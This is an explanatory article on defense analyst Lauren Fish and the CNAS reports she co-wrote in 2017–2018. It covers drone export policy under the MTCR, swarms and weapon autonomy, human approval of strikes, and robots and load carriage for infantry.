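# Lauren Fish on drones, robotics and autonomy in future warfare

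## Who Lauren Fish is and what she wrote

Lauren Fish is a defense analyst. In 2017 and 2018, as a research associate at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, she co-wrote several reports on drones, robotics and the future of the infantry. One is about American drone exports, and another is about the weapons the United States would need against a well-armed state such as China or Russia. The rest belong to a series called "Super Soldiers", on protecting foot soldiers with equipment ranging from lighter body armor to powered suits and robots that carry their load.

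Fish came to these subjects from policy rather than engineering. Her profile at the think tank CNAS, *Lauren Fish*, lists a degree in international affairs from the University of Colorado at Boulder and a master's in security studies from Georgetown University. It also lists four years as a compensation consultant in San Francisco, a Pentagon internship on Middle East policy, and a fellowship with Senator Tom Cotton, for whom she worked mainly on defense reform, terrorism and the Middle East. At CNAS she worked in the defense program and its Future of Warfare Initiative. She was publishing there by late 2016 and had left by October 2018, while the last reports with her name on them were still coming out.

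### The forecast behind the reports

The Future of Warfare Initiative grew out of *20YY: Preparing for War in the Robotic Age*, a paper that CNAS published in January 2014, by Robert Work, then the think tank's chief executive, and Shawn Brimley, its executive vice president. They built on a 1993 prediction by Michael Vickers, written for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's unit for studying long-term military competition. Vickers argued that guided weapons and the sensor networks that aim them would spread widely, until American planners had to think about fighting an opponent equipped much like themselves. Work and Brimley thought this parity was only the preliminary to "an entirely new warfighting regime" in which uninhabited and autonomous systems play the central part, for the United States and its adversaries alike. *Building the Future Force* (Brimley, Hendrix and colleagues,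 2018), which Fish co-wrote, retells this history and quotes that phrase from the 2014 paper.

Brimley and Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official who directed the new initiative, gave the reasons in *20YY: The Future of Warfare* (Scharre and Brimley, 2014), the article that launched the paper. Commercial information technology drives robotics, so the United States could not expect the kind of monopoly it had with stealth or GPS, and the change would come whether or not it moved first. Uncrewed machines can also take risks that crewed ones cannot. If they are cheap enough to lose, a commander can send many of them, let them absorb the enemy's more expensive missiles, and fight on with those that remain, whereas losing one costly aircraft is a catastrophe. Networked machines can also coordinate faster than people can direct them. Scharre and Brimley expected the speed of the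 machines to dominate at the tactical level, but they still wanted humans to set the mission and authorize strikes.

The Senate confirmed Work as deputy secretary of defense in April 2014, and he brought the argument to the Pentagon. His main project there until 2017 was the "Third Offset", a strategy to restore the American military's technological lead. An offset is a technical advantage that makes up for an opponent's strength in numbers. The first was nuclear weapons, and the second was guided weapons and stealth. Michèle Flournoy, a co-founder of CNAS, writes in her foreword to *Building the Future Force* that the 2014 paper became the intellectual foundation of the strategy. She was describing her own think tank's influence, in a foreword that also pays tribute to Brimley, who had died two months before publication. But the link between the paper and the strategy is clear, because Work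 co-wrote one and ran the other.

Fish's Small Wars Journal author page, *Lauren Fish*, lists her affiliation as the "20YY Future of Warfare Initiative". She therefore joined a group that already had its thesis, and the reports she worked on mostly take the spread of uninhabited systems as given and focus on what the American government should do about it.

### Drones and degrees of autonomy

A drone is an aircraft with no person on board, flown remotely or by its own software. CNAS's writers often prefer the term "uninhabited aircraft". Drones range from shop-bought quadcopters to the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed aircraft of the U.S. Air Force. Brimley and colleagues at one point use the word "drone" for uninhabited systems of every kind, but the narrower sense is more useful because export rules treat aircraft separately.

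Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task without human input once someone has started it. An aircraft with no pilot aboard is not necessarily autonomous. A crew on the ground flies the Predator, the Reaper's predecessor, over a satellite link. A machine's autonomy also varies from task to task, so a drone may hold its course by itself while a person does the aiming. In CNAS's *Emerging Technologies* (2018), Fish and three co-authors describe several degrees of autonomy, most of which have a civilian counterpart.

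| Degree | What the person does | Everyday example | Military example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers throughout | A camera drone on a hand controller | A Predator and its ground crew |
| "Follow me" | Chooses what the machine follows | An off-the-shelf drone that tracks a cyclist | A ground robot that trails a squad with its gear |
| Autonomous operation with human oversight | Sets the goal and can step in | A self-driving car with a safety driver | A Navy cargo helicopter system that picks its own landing site while troops supervise |

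The same degree of autonomy can be easy to achieve in the air and hard on the ground, where potholes and foliage confuse sensors and an army has no detailed road map. The four authors note that in 2018 the equipment that let the Army's tracked load carrier drive itself cost more than the vehicle.

With weapons, the task that matters is choosing the target. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. This wording follows the Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09. Scharre led the working group that drafted the directive, according to the author notes in *Drone Proliferation* (Catalano Ewers, Fish and colleagues, 2017). A human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each engagement before the weapon uses force, much as a customer must approve a payment that a banking app has prepared. A spam filter is closer to an autonomous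 weapon because it removes messages using criteria someone set earlier, without a person checking each one first.

Weapons that fire on their own while a person watches and can stop them fall between the two. More than 30 nations had defensive systems of this kind by 2018, according to CNAS's *Meet the New Robot Army* (2018). The article also raises the question of what happens when a Predator has as much autonomy as a driverless car. The Predator was less autonomous than the car, which may surprise readers who think of military technology as more advanced. Policy had as much to do with this as engineering did.

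### The reports

Elisa Catalano Ewers, Fish, Michael Horowitz, Alexandra Sander and Scharre addressed *Drone Proliferation* to the new Trump administration. The paper appeared in June 2017 in a series called "Papers for the President". They counted more than 30 nations that had armed drones or were developing them, and at least 90 that had unarmed ones. They ask how the United States should adapt its export rules and its own conduct to a drone market it no longer controls. Their best-known recommendation is to sell armed drones more freely to close partners, with conditions.

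*Building the Future Force* followed in March 2018. Brimley wrote it with Jerry Hendrix, a retired Navy captain who led the defense program, and three research associates, Fish, Adam Routh and Alexander Velez-Green. They wrote for the Pentagon's planners about anti-access/area denial, the combination of sensors, missiles and air defenses that a state uses to keep an opponent's forces out of a region. They ask what American forces would need in order to find and hit moving targets inside such a region in 2025 and after. Their answer includes swarms of drones, but they leave officials to decide whether those drones may attack without a human's approval.

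The Super Soldiers series consists of seven reports published between April and November 2018. CNAS did the study for the Army Research Laboratory, which wanted to know where research money would do most for the survival of soldiers on foot over the next 20 to 30 years, so the main readers were Army scientists and technologists. Fish co-wrote at least six of the seven. *Soldier Protection Today* (Fish and Scharre 2018) examines how well current body armor works and what it leaves exposed. Fish and Scharre also wrote *Protecting Warfighters from Blast Injury*, on the damage that explosions do to the brain, and CNAS's *The Soldier's Heavy Load* (2018), published on September 26, which covers how carrying 90 to 140 pounds affects a soldier's ability to move, notice things and shoot. *Emerging Technologies*, published in October by Scharre, Fish, Amy Schafer and Katherine Kuzminski, covers new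 armor materials, powered suits, robots and batteries. Scharre and Fish then wrote *Human Performance Enhancement*, on the technology and ethics of enhancing soldiers' bodies and minds, and joined Schafer and Kuzminski again to write the closing summary. CNAS marked the end of the series on November 29 with a panel and a demonstration of an exoskeleton, a rigid frame that a soldier wears to bear weight.

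### What she wrote alone

Fish's signed commentaries are on a different subject, the combatant commands through which the American military runs its operations. When she wrote, six of the nine commands covered regions, such as Europe or the Pacific, and three covered functions, such as transport. In *Why the Trump Administration Should Adopt a Mission-Oriented Combatant Command Structure* (The National Interest, 2016), she proposed abolishing the regional commands and giving each commander a mission instead. Her main example was Russia. Countering it called for knowledge of Eastern Europe and Syria, cyber capabilities, transport and special forces. Those responsibilities were spread over five commands, even though a move against Russia in one place affects the chances of cooperation in another. Under her plan, one officer would be responsible for the whole problem and draw specialists from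 the rest of the military. She had already written her master's thesis at Georgetown on reforming the same commands. *Combatant Commands in an Era of Multi-Domain Battle* (Defense News, 2017) makes the same proposal on the basis of a doctrine then in fashion, under which forces use strength in one domain, such as cyber or space, to create an opening in another.

She anticipated two objections. The first was that missions would overlap and commanders would have to sort out who does what. She answered that regional borders create the same problem in worse places. The second was that changing missions often might look like making policy in reaction to headlines. She replied that the law already required a review of the command plan every two years. A harder problem is that her own missions of countering Russia, containing China and stabilizing the Middle East roughly match the existing European,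 Pacific and Central Commands, as she acknowledged. The reform would therefore change what commanders may do outside their regions more than it would change the map, and that may not require abolishing anything.

Wilson VornDick, a Navy Reserve commander, cited Fish's proposal in the War on the Rocks article *Home and Forward Commands Should Replace the Geographic Combatant Commands*, among the plans that would abolish the regional commands. He offered a compromise with one command for the homeland and at least two that could deploy anywhere. Pentagon planners have since leaned toward keeping commands organized by region, which Fish wanted to end. A plan that Responsible Statecraft described in December 2025 would cut the number of commands from 11 to 8 by merging regions into larger ones.

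Neither commentary deals with drones or autonomous weapons. The only subject she addressed both on her own and in the reports is the weight that soldiers carry. In March 2017, more than a year before *The Soldier's Heavy Load*, she posted a series of tweets about exosuits (soft powered garments that assist the muscles) and the opening of combat jobs to women. Watson and Peniston (2017) quoted several in *The D Brief*, a Defense One newsletter. She wrote that the recommended load had been about a third of body weight for over a century. That comes to 56 pounds for the average male Marine, who weighs about 170 pounds, and 43 for the average woman, who weighs about 130, but actual loads in the recent wars had exceeded 80 to 100 pounds. The load matters for women in combat units because, by her figures, a 50-pound pack is 29 percent of the average man's weight and 38 percent of the average woman's.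 A week after the tweets, she discussed the same subject in a podcast interview, CNAS's *Lauren Fish on Exosuits and Gender Integration in the Military* (2017).

### How much of the reports is hers

A co-author puts her name to a whole text without having thought of every idea in it. CNAS takes no institutional positions and leaves responsibility with the authors jointly. How much one can infer about Fish in particular varies by report.

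*Drone Proliferation* is the work least attributable to Fish herself. It lists its authors alphabetically, so her second place doesn't show how much she contributed. The report closed a two-year project, and its authors thank a former colleague, Ben FitzGerald, for many of its ideas. Fish wrote none of the project's earlier papers listed in the report. The guests on CNAS's podcast about it, also titled *Drone Proliferation* (2017), were Sander and another drone specialist, Dan Gettinger. *Building the Future Force* lists Brimley first and the others after "with". Flournoy recalls that he could have written it alone but chose to bring in three young researchers to help them develop as analysts.

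The Super Soldiers reports are a better guide. Fish is listed before Scharre on three of them, which cover armor, blast injury and load. That is also alphabetical order, but the series did not follow it, since Scharre comes first on *Human Performance Enhancement* and on both four-author reports. The order therefore probably reflects who did most of the work. The tweets also suggest this, because the one-third rule, the interwar research and the average Marine's weight all reappear in *The Soldier's Heavy Load*. Scharre spoke to the press about that report, telling Rose (2018), in *CNAS report examines impact of heavy gear load on soldiers*, that he had once carried 160 pounds on a mission in Afghanistan. But the interview dates from October 2018, when Fish had already left, so her absence from it is weak evidence about who wrote what.

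There is no comparable record of Fish's work on autonomous weapons. The passage on them in *Building the Future Force* has five authors, and it probably owes more to Brimley than to Fish, because he had made the forecast behind it four years earlier.

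## The 2017 report on drone exports

For years the United States limited the spread of drones mainly by declining to sell them. Catalano Ewers and colleagues argued that by 2017 this no longer worked. Israel and China sold drones abroad, more countries were building their own, and a partner that Washington turned away could buy a similar aircraft from China. The United States then lost influence over how the buyer used the aircraft, and the two militaries found it harder to operate together with equipment from different suppliers. American manufacturers also lost customers, which Catalano Ewers and colleagues thought would eventually end the U.S. military's technical lead. They therefore called for conditional sales to close partners.

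The 2017 report lists five aims of American drone policy: keeping the United States legally and politically free to use drones, staying technologically ahead of competitors, strengthening partners' forces, slowing the spread of harmful drone technology, and influencing how other countries use drones. Refusing to export helps only to slow the spread, and according to the report it achieves little even there. It leaves partners weaker and American firms poorer, and the government cannot attach conditions to drones it did not sell. Secrecy about American drone strikes creates a similar conflict between aims. It was meant to preserve officials' freedom of action, but it made the strikes look unlawful and could encourage other governments to ignore the law too.

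### A missile rule for aircraft

Much of the reluctance to sell came from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement that seven countries founded in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members and also covers delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. It is not a treaty, and each member applies the guidelines through its own export laws. The strictest class, Category I, covers any unmanned system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. Members accept a "strong presumption of denial" for these systems and rarely approve a sale. The presumption holds even if the drone is unarmed and the buyer is an ally. Category II covers less sensitive items, including drones that fly 300 kilometers with a smaller load, and members decide on those case by case. Piloted aircraft are exempt.

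In 1987 most drones were one-way targets for weapons practice, so it made sense to class them with missiles. Modern drones fly back and land, so the report suggested that the United States could read the guidelines as covering only vehicles that do not return. The table compares the rule with that proposal.

| Aircraft | Under the MTCR guidelines | Under the authors' reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile that carries 500 kg over 300 km | Category I: strong presumption of denial | No change, because it flies one way |
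| MQ-9 Reaper | Category I, armed or unarmed | Outside the regime, like a crewed aircraft |
| Predator XP, a smaller export drone | Category II: case-by-case decision | Outside the regime |
| Large cargo plane that can fly with or without a pilot | Presumably Category I, although an ordinary cargo plane is exempt | Outside the regime |

The cargo plane is the strangest of these cases. An optionally piloted aircraft has both a cockpit and software for flying without a crew, so it can fly with or without a pilot. The report predicted that airliners, which are already highly automated, would develop in this direction. Countries that obeyed the MTCR would then shut themselves out of the market for large commercial drones. Horowitz (2017), a co-author of the report, gave a military example in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, writing that it was harder for the United States to sell a NATO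 ally an unarmed Reaper than an F-35 fighter.

A new reading was more practical than changing the MTCR guidelines, which requires a consensus of members, including Russia. As a milder option, the authors suggested keeping the classification but overcoming the presumption of denial more often for key partners. In either case, they wanted Washington to work with other members to change the guidelines over time.

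The 500-kilogram line also encourages evasion. Horowitz pointed out that China's armed export drones had declared payloads just under it. An Israeli firm was selling India a version of the Heron TP with a declared payload of 450 kilograms, while the version that Israel flew was in Category I. Nobody can verify such figures, and 50 kilograms makes little difference to what a drone can do. This supports the report's argument that the line is arbitrary, but weakens its claim that the rule held back American industry, because a manufacturer could keep a drone under the line, as with the Predator XP.

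### Jordan and the Chinese market

The report's main example is the Obama administration's refusal in 2014 to sell unarmed Predator XP drones to Jordan, which received more than $300 million a year in American military aid and already flew American F-16 fighters. Jordan bought a more capable drone from China, the CH-4, which can carry out both surveillance and strikes and is comparable to the Reaper. Satellite images showed one at a Jordanian air base in 2016.

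Although this is good evidence that buyers go elsewhere, it does little to support a case against the MTCR. The Predator XP was in Category II, so the guidelines left the decision to American officials, who refused.

According to the 2017 report, at least 16 countries had armed drones and 20 more were trying to develop them. Five of the 16 (the United States, Israel, China, Iran and Turkey) made their own. The other 11 had bought them, ten from China and one, Britain, from the United States. The market for armed drones was still small. Of the 439 drones that countries transferred abroad between 2010 and 2014, only 11 carried weapons. Most of the trade was in reconnaissance drones, and Israel accounted for more than 60 percent of drone transfers over three decades.

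Counting all ten of China's customers also overstates how much the United States lost by refusing sales. The ten include Myanmar and Turkmenistan, which were not close American partners. Only five (Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) appear among the traditional American partners in the Washington Institute's *How Washington's Drone Policy Is Catching Up to Reality*, and the only American refusal described in the 2017 report was to Jordan. The Emirates had unarmed Predator XPs from the United States and armed drones from China, so selling a partner unarmed drones did not necessarily stop it from getting armed ones from China.

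### Software

The authors expected export controls to become less effective because drones depend on software, which anyone who has it can copy and send in large numbers at almost no cost. A drone's autonomy also doesn't depend on its size or price. The DJI Mavic, a small quadcopter that sold for less than $1,000, could take off and land by itself, follow a GPS route, track a moving object and avoid obstacles. The authors rated its flight as more autonomous than a Reaper's. They also described kits of sensors and controls that could convert an existing aircraft to fly without a pilot, so a rule about airframes would no longer control who has drones.

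The comparison with the Mavic is about flying and has limits, because a quadcopter cannot carry a Reaper's weapons or stay up for a day. Horowitz thought the real obstacle for most countries was organizational, because a military needs to process large amounts of intelligence in real time to use a big drone well. The report is not quite consistent about software. It calls stopping the spread of software nearly impossible, yet it lists "advanced autonomy" among the technologies whose spread the United States could still slow. The reasoning may have been that a military can guard its own most advanced code more easily than code already on sale.

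### Influencing how others use drones

The authors thought the spread of drones was inevitable, so much of their advice concerns how countries use them. A February 2015 policy already required buyers of American military drones to obey international law, use force only with a lawful basis, and not use the drones for unlawful surveillance or force against their own people. Buyers also had to train operators, as appropriate, to reduce accidental harm. In October 2016 the United States led a Joint Declaration on the export and use of armed drones, which more than 40 countries signed. It affirms that international law applies and encourages voluntary reporting of exports, but it is not binding. China, Israel and Turkey did not sign. Of the ten countries that had bought armed drones from China, only Nigeria signed.

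The authors wanted more countries to join, and they wanted the United States to disclose more about its own strikes so that it could credibly criticize other countries' strikes. In July 2016 the government published its first summary of strikes outside active war zones, acknowledging 473 strikes from 2009 to 2015 and between 64 and 116 civilian deaths. Independent organizations estimated 200 to 900 civilian deaths. The pace then rose from one strike every 5.4 days under Obama to about one a day in the first months of the Trump administration.

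Another concern was that drones would make clashes between states more common, since neither side risks a pilot. CNAS had surveyed drone experts and members of the American and Indian public. Respondents were more willing to risk a drone than a crewed aircraft, and more willing to shoot one down, but less inclined to escalate after an attack on a drone. Several cases fit this pattern. Syria reportedly shot down an American Predator in 2015, and Turkey shot down a suspected Russian drone later that year. Neither incident led to retaliation. The report did not assume that this restraint would last, especially where two states claim the same airspace. It recommended wargames on such crises and a study of nuclear-armed drones.

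### The case against looser exports

Schörnig (2017), in *Preserve Past Achievements!*, a report from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, warned against weakening the MTCR without a broader regime to replace it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, objected in 2018 that if members relaxed the controls on drones, they could later relax those on conventionally armed missiles, which also have a growing role in ordinary warfare. Some analysts now support a similar change. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for selective exports of more capable American missiles as well as drones.

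The 2017 report accepted that concern about setting a bad precedent was legitimate. Horowitz replied that leaving drones in the regime was also dangerous. If members sell drones despite the rule, the regime looks ineffective, and another member can cite those sales to justify selling ballistic missiles. He suggested a separate agreement for drones. He and Schörnig therefore disagreed largely about whether to relax the old rule before a new one existed. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, there is still no dedicated, binding instrument governing armed drones.

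Other critics worried about who would buy the drones. Thrall and Cohen (2020), in *Trump's dismal drone policy*, pointed out that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had illegally passed American weapons to militias in Yemen, and that some had reached al Qaeda and the Islamic State. The Saudi, Emirati and Jordanian governments also had a history of spying on their own people, and surveillance drones would help them do more of it. Thrall and Cohen thought American checks on how buyers use weapons had done little to prevent such misuse. They also expected Russia and China to take American sales as permission to sell more freely.

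The report answered fears about abuse by arguing that such countries could get drones anyway, and that a sale with conditions and training gave the United States some influence. But that influence depends on what happens when a buyer breaks the conditions, and the report proposes no penalty. This mattered for the most likely sales, since 22 members of Congress had asked Trump in April 2017 to allow Reaper sales to Jordan and the Emirates. Thrall and Cohen's argument about China is less convincing. By 2017 China had sold armed drones to ten countries, while the United States had delivered them to one, so American restraint was evidently not holding China back.

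### What happened after 2017

American policy moved toward the report's main recommendation in stages, though manufacturers had been pressing for looser rules long before it appeared. In June 2017 Trump agreed to sell India the Guardian, an unarmed maritime version of the Reaper. CNAS's *Time for US to treat modern drones like aircraft, not missiles* (2017) welcomed the sale as a first step. The CNAS page for that commentary doesn't name Fish or anyone else as its author.

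A new export policy followed in April 2018. According to the Stimson Center, it let manufacturers negotiate directly with foreign buyers and ended the government's special scrutiny of laser designators, which mark targets for guided weapons. It also made enhanced monitoring of how buyers use drones possible but no longer required. *Drone Proliferation* had called for easier sales with firm conditions, and the new policy weakened one means of enforcing those conditions.

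The presumption of denial for Category I drones remained until July 24, 2020. The United States had been proposing changes to the other MTCR members since 2017, but it now reinterpreted the guidelines on its own to treat selected drones that cannot fly faster than 800 kilometers per hour, including the Reaper, as if they were in Category II. This was close to what the report wanted, but it classified drones by speed instead of by whether they return. Close allies had explicitly asked Washington not to do this, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*. The Biden administration kept the policy. On September 15, 2025, eight years after the report recommended treating drones "more like traditional aircraft," the State Department went further and announced that it would review requests for drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighters.

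The report had also called for clear criteria for approving sales. The Washington Institute supported the 2025 change but found it still unclear which drones the government would sell and to whom.

The United States made few sales at first after the 2020 change. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) records 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States from 2018 to September 2023. Turkey made 65 percent of them, China 26 percent and the United States 8 percent, or about six sales. The 2017 report predicted that China's near-monopoly would weaken as the United States and Israel sold more. It noted that Turkey had armed drones and used them at home, but did not mention it as a future exporter.

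Turkey's rise complicates the argument about the MTCR, because Turkey has been a member since 1997 and designed its Bayraktar drone to fall in Category II, as Project Ploughshares' *New export regime needed for drones* notes. CNAS still blames American adherence to the regime for the competition from China and Turkey, but it also attributes Turkey's success to quick delivery and good publicity from the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine, and describes Turkish drones as low-cost. Relaxing American export rules would not necessarily give the United States any of these advantages.

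The gap has since widened. Between the start of 2021 and November 2026, 24 countries obtained their first armed drones from Turkey, according to Drone Wars UK's *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). The count covers medium-altitude, long-endurance (MALE) drones, which are large and reusable, such as the Reaper and the Bayraktar. Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) reported that China's exports of this class had tailed off. American sales have grown, but mostly within NATO. The Netherlands, Spain and Italy have armed their American drones, Belgium has received new ones, and Germany has ordered eight for delivery from 2028.

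Sales in the Gulf are a better test of the new policy, since the old one was most restrictive there. The United States approved the sale of eight MQ-9Bs, a newer version of the Reaper, to Qatar in March 2025. Saudi Arabia asked for more than 100 MQ-9s that spring. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that the September change would allow that sale.

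Some of China's early customers had problems with their drones. Jordan bought six CH-4s, was reportedly unhappy with their performance and put them up for sale. In 2019 an American military report suggested that only one of Iraq's CH-4s still worked, because of crashes and maintenance problems. Iraq still acquired the larger Chinese CH-5 later, so buyers who had trouble with Chinese drones did not necessarily go back to the United States.

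The market has also moved toward drones that the report's proposal would not have made easier to export. CNAS found that sales of loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then crash into it, were accelerating. Because these drones fly one way, the report's reading of the MTCR would still group them with missiles. However, most carry far less than 500 kilograms, and Iran, a major supplier, is outside the regime.

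The 2017 report correctly predicted that more countries would use armed drones across borders. It said only the United States and Britain had done so by then, although Drone Wars UK lists an Iranian strike in Syria in 2016. France began striking targets in Mali in 2019, and in October 2026 Niger accused Chad of a drone attack on its territory, which Chad denied. Abuse and error have spread too. Burkina Faso received Turkish drones in the spring of 2022, and that August its army admitted that air strikes had killed up to 37 civilians. Victims and their families said drones had carried out the strikes. Deaths like these support the critics' fears about how buyers use armed drones, but they also show that American restraint in selling drones does not prevent such deaths. It is still unknown whether American conditions on sales would have made such strikes less likely, because the United States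 has sold few armed drones to governments fighting insurgents at home.

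## Swarms, robots and weapons that choose targets

Ground crews chose the targets for the armed drones that countries were buying in 2017. *Building the Future Force*, published nine months after the export report, deals with a war in which crews might be unable to do this because the enemy jams the radio link or the fighting moves too fast for them to follow. Brimley and colleagues came to this problem by considering the mobile missiles they expected America's opponents to rely on.

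### Hiding and finding

Brimley and colleagues wrote that ballistic missiles in anti-access defenses could already reach ships 3,000 to 4,000 kilometers away, and they expected future air defenses to hit aircraft more than 600 kilometers away. They also expected nearly all anti-ship launchers to be mobile. Many would be able to leave the road, and some would sit inside standard shipping containers. American forces could map fixed launchers in peacetime and strike them in the first hours of a war, but mobile ones would be harder to find. The defender's weapons are also cheaper. In 2015 China could build 1,200 of its DF-21D missiles for the price of one American aircraft carrier.

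Weapons this accurate will usually hit whatever the people firing them can see, so the advantage goes to the side that stays hidden long enough to find and strike the other first. The report builds on Scharre's earlier testimony, which described future war as a contest of hiding and finding. Planners divide the work into finding a target, "fixing" it (tracking it continuously) and finishing it. Tracking is the hard part when the target is a truck. A truck-mounted launcher that a satellite spots in the open may reach a forest or a tunnel before a missile arrives, and the enemy will meanwhile be jamming signals and attacking the satellites.

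The authors thought the United States had too few sensors for this, and that many of them cost too much to lose. They wanted constellations of small satellites, which could cost as little as $150,000 each. A large satellite cost $200 million on average, enough to buy about 1,300 of the cheapest small ones. Each small satellite does less, and the authors conceded that a constellation might not be cheaper overall, since it needs more ground stations and links between satellites. But an enemy would have to destroy far more satellites to blind American forces. A satellite in low orbit passes over a target area in about ten minutes, not the few hours the authors claimed, so following a truck takes many satellites in succession. This makes the case for large constellations stronger than the authors presented it.

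So many sensors would produce more data than human analysts could read. Brimley and colleagues wanted machine learning to combine images, signals and other intelligence and pick out likely targets. They expected opponents to use the same technique against American aircraft. A stealth bomber shows up only faintly on any one sensor, but software may locate it by merging several faint signals from different angles.

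Once the software locates a target, a weapon has to reach it before it moves. Commanders can station the weapon nearby in advance or fire a very fast one from far away. The report recommends both, but they differ in how much a machine must decide by itself.

### The case for swarms

A swarm is a group of networked drones that coordinate their actions. In the swarm the report describes, stealth aircraft carry the drones to the target area and release them. Each drone has only a fraction of a bomber's weapons, but together they can be in many places at once. They can also saturate a defense by attacking in greater numbers than it can stop. If a hypothetical air defense battery could stop 20 attackers before reloading and 50 drones arrived together, 30 would get through.

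Swarms are also a partial hedge against the decline of stealth, because an enemy whose sensors can find a bomber still cannot destroy a whole swarm with one missile. But the drones need a stealth aircraft to carry them close to the target, and the authors wanted designers to favor stealth, maneuverability and weapons over endurance. If the aircraft had to release the drones from farther away, they might not have the range to reach the target. Stealth would also make each drone more expensive, when the authors wanted weapons cheap enough to replace in large numbers. They also expected America's opponents to use swarms against American aircraft and missiles.

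### The question the report leaves open

Brimley and colleagues wrote that to get the full benefit of swarms, officials will have to decide whether "uninhabited strike assets should be authorized to engage targets" when the speed of the engagement or interference with communications prevents a distant controller from approving in time. They did not say what officials should decide.

The report treats speed and interference together, but they call for different rules. When the enemy jams the link to a group of drones, a person may already have had time to choose the target, and a cautious commander can program the drones to come home if they lose contact. Speed is harder to plan around. A ship's crew facing dozens of incoming missiles may be too slow to approve each shot, even with a perfect link to the ship's defenses. A government could sensibly let machines fire without approval in that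 situation but forbid it when a link is jammed.

The report comes closer to an answer elsewhere in the same chapter, where it recommends small guided bombs that recognize targets themselves, using criteria people have set or approved, so that a bomb can still find its target if the wider sensor network fails. A person would approve a type of target, such as a missile launcher, and the bomb would pick the individual vehicle. Such a bomb is an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, unless an operator has already selected the particular vehicles it may hit. Much therefore depends on how broad a category a person may approve, over how large an area and for how long, but the report sets no limits on these.

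### Whether faster missiles keep a person in charge

The authors did suggest that hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, could avoid the question. They wrote that one of the greatest benefits of these weapons is that they help keep a human in the loop. A person far away could approve a strike, and the missile would arrive while the information was still current. Without such a weapon, commanders might have to rely on drones already in the area, which might need to attack without approval.

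An illustrative calculation, which is not in the report, shows to what extent this works. It assumes that the target is a launcher 1,000 kilometers away that drives off in an unknown direction at 40 kilometers an hour as soon as a sensor sees it. The last column also assumes that the people in charge take ten minutes to approve the strike.

| Missile | Flight time | Distance the launcher travels | Area it could be in | Area after a ten-minute approval |
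|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypersonic, 1.5 km per second | 11 minutes | 7 km | 170 square km | 620 square km |
| Subsonic, 250 m per second | 67 minutes | 44 km | 6,200 square km | 8,200 square km |

The hypersonic missile is six times as fast, which makes the area to search 36 times smaller because area grows with the square of distance. This large reduction supports the paper's claim, but the launcher may still be up to seven kilometers from where the sensor saw it, and something has to find it again. An operator can send the missile a new position during the flight, but this requires the communications that the enemy is trying to jam. Otherwise the missile's own software must distinguish the launcher from other vehicles nearby. In that case, the person who approved the launch intended to hit the launcher, but the software decides which vehicle the missile hits.

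The table also shows that a slow decision matters more when the missile is fast. Ten minutes of deliberation makes the search area about a third larger for the subsonic missile and more than three times larger for the hypersonic one. Commanders who bought hypersonic missiles to keep a person in the loop would therefore be under pressure to hurry that person. None of this applies to fixed targets such as bunkers and airfields. For those, the claim holds without much qualification, although slower missiles also leave time for human approval.

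### Nuclear-armed drones

With nuclear weapons, the risk of losing communications is an argument against autonomy. The 2017 report on drone exports warned that a nuclear-armed drone on patrol would require great trust in its onboard autonomy and its communications. The difficulty is maintaining positive control, which means that nuclear weapons are used if, and only if, someone with the authority has ordered it. A bomber crew that loses contact can follow its standing orders, question a doubtful message or turn back. If a drone is programmed to do nothing without contact, an enemy could prevent it from attacking by jamming its communications, but if its software may attack without contact, an error could start a nuclear war. The same choice arises with conventional swarms, but a mistaken strike would destroy far less, so a government might accept autonomy for swarms and still rule it out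 for nuclear weapons.

### Robots that accompany soldiers

CNAS's *Emerging Technologies*, published seven months after *Building the Future Force*, is about robots that work within sight of the people they support. It calls them robotic teammates and lists five jobs for them: carrying a squad's gear, delivering supplies quickly, scouting, shielding soldiers from bullets and blasts, and adding firepower. It recommends that the Army continue its Squad Mission Equipment Transport program, which was developing a load carrier, and keep working on autonomous resupply. Battery power would limit how long any of these robots could operate.

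Shielding is the least familiar of the five. Body armor lies against the wearer, so it can't use materials that absorb a bullet's impact by bending far inward. A robot can hold a shield some distance in front of a soldier, where that bending does no harm. The authors therefore suggested research into these materials, and into mounting protection on flying robots as well as ground ones.

Only the last job, firepower, raises the question of who chooses targets, and that question is easier to answer for an armed robot than for a swarm. A soldier walking near the robot can often see what it is aiming at and can control it over a short radio link, which is harder to jam than one reaching hundreds of kilometers into enemy territory. Keeping a human in the loop is therefore most practical when machines work beside people and least practical in the distant strikes that *Building the Future Force*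 describes.

### Ukraine and the American plans

The war in Ukraine has tested the jamming problem on a large scale, with both armies jamming the radio links of small attack drones. Some drones now carry software that tracks a target the pilot has picked, so they can finish the attack after the link drops. Others trail a fiber-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, so the pilot can steer until impact. In both cases a person still chooses the target, so the drones can attack despite jamming without leaving that decision to a machine. Neither method would help much with the report's problem, however, because a cable reaches only tens of kilometers and a pilot cannot pick out a launcher that nobody has found yet.

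Activists say drones that choose their own targets have occasionally appeared in conflict zones but are not widely used, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

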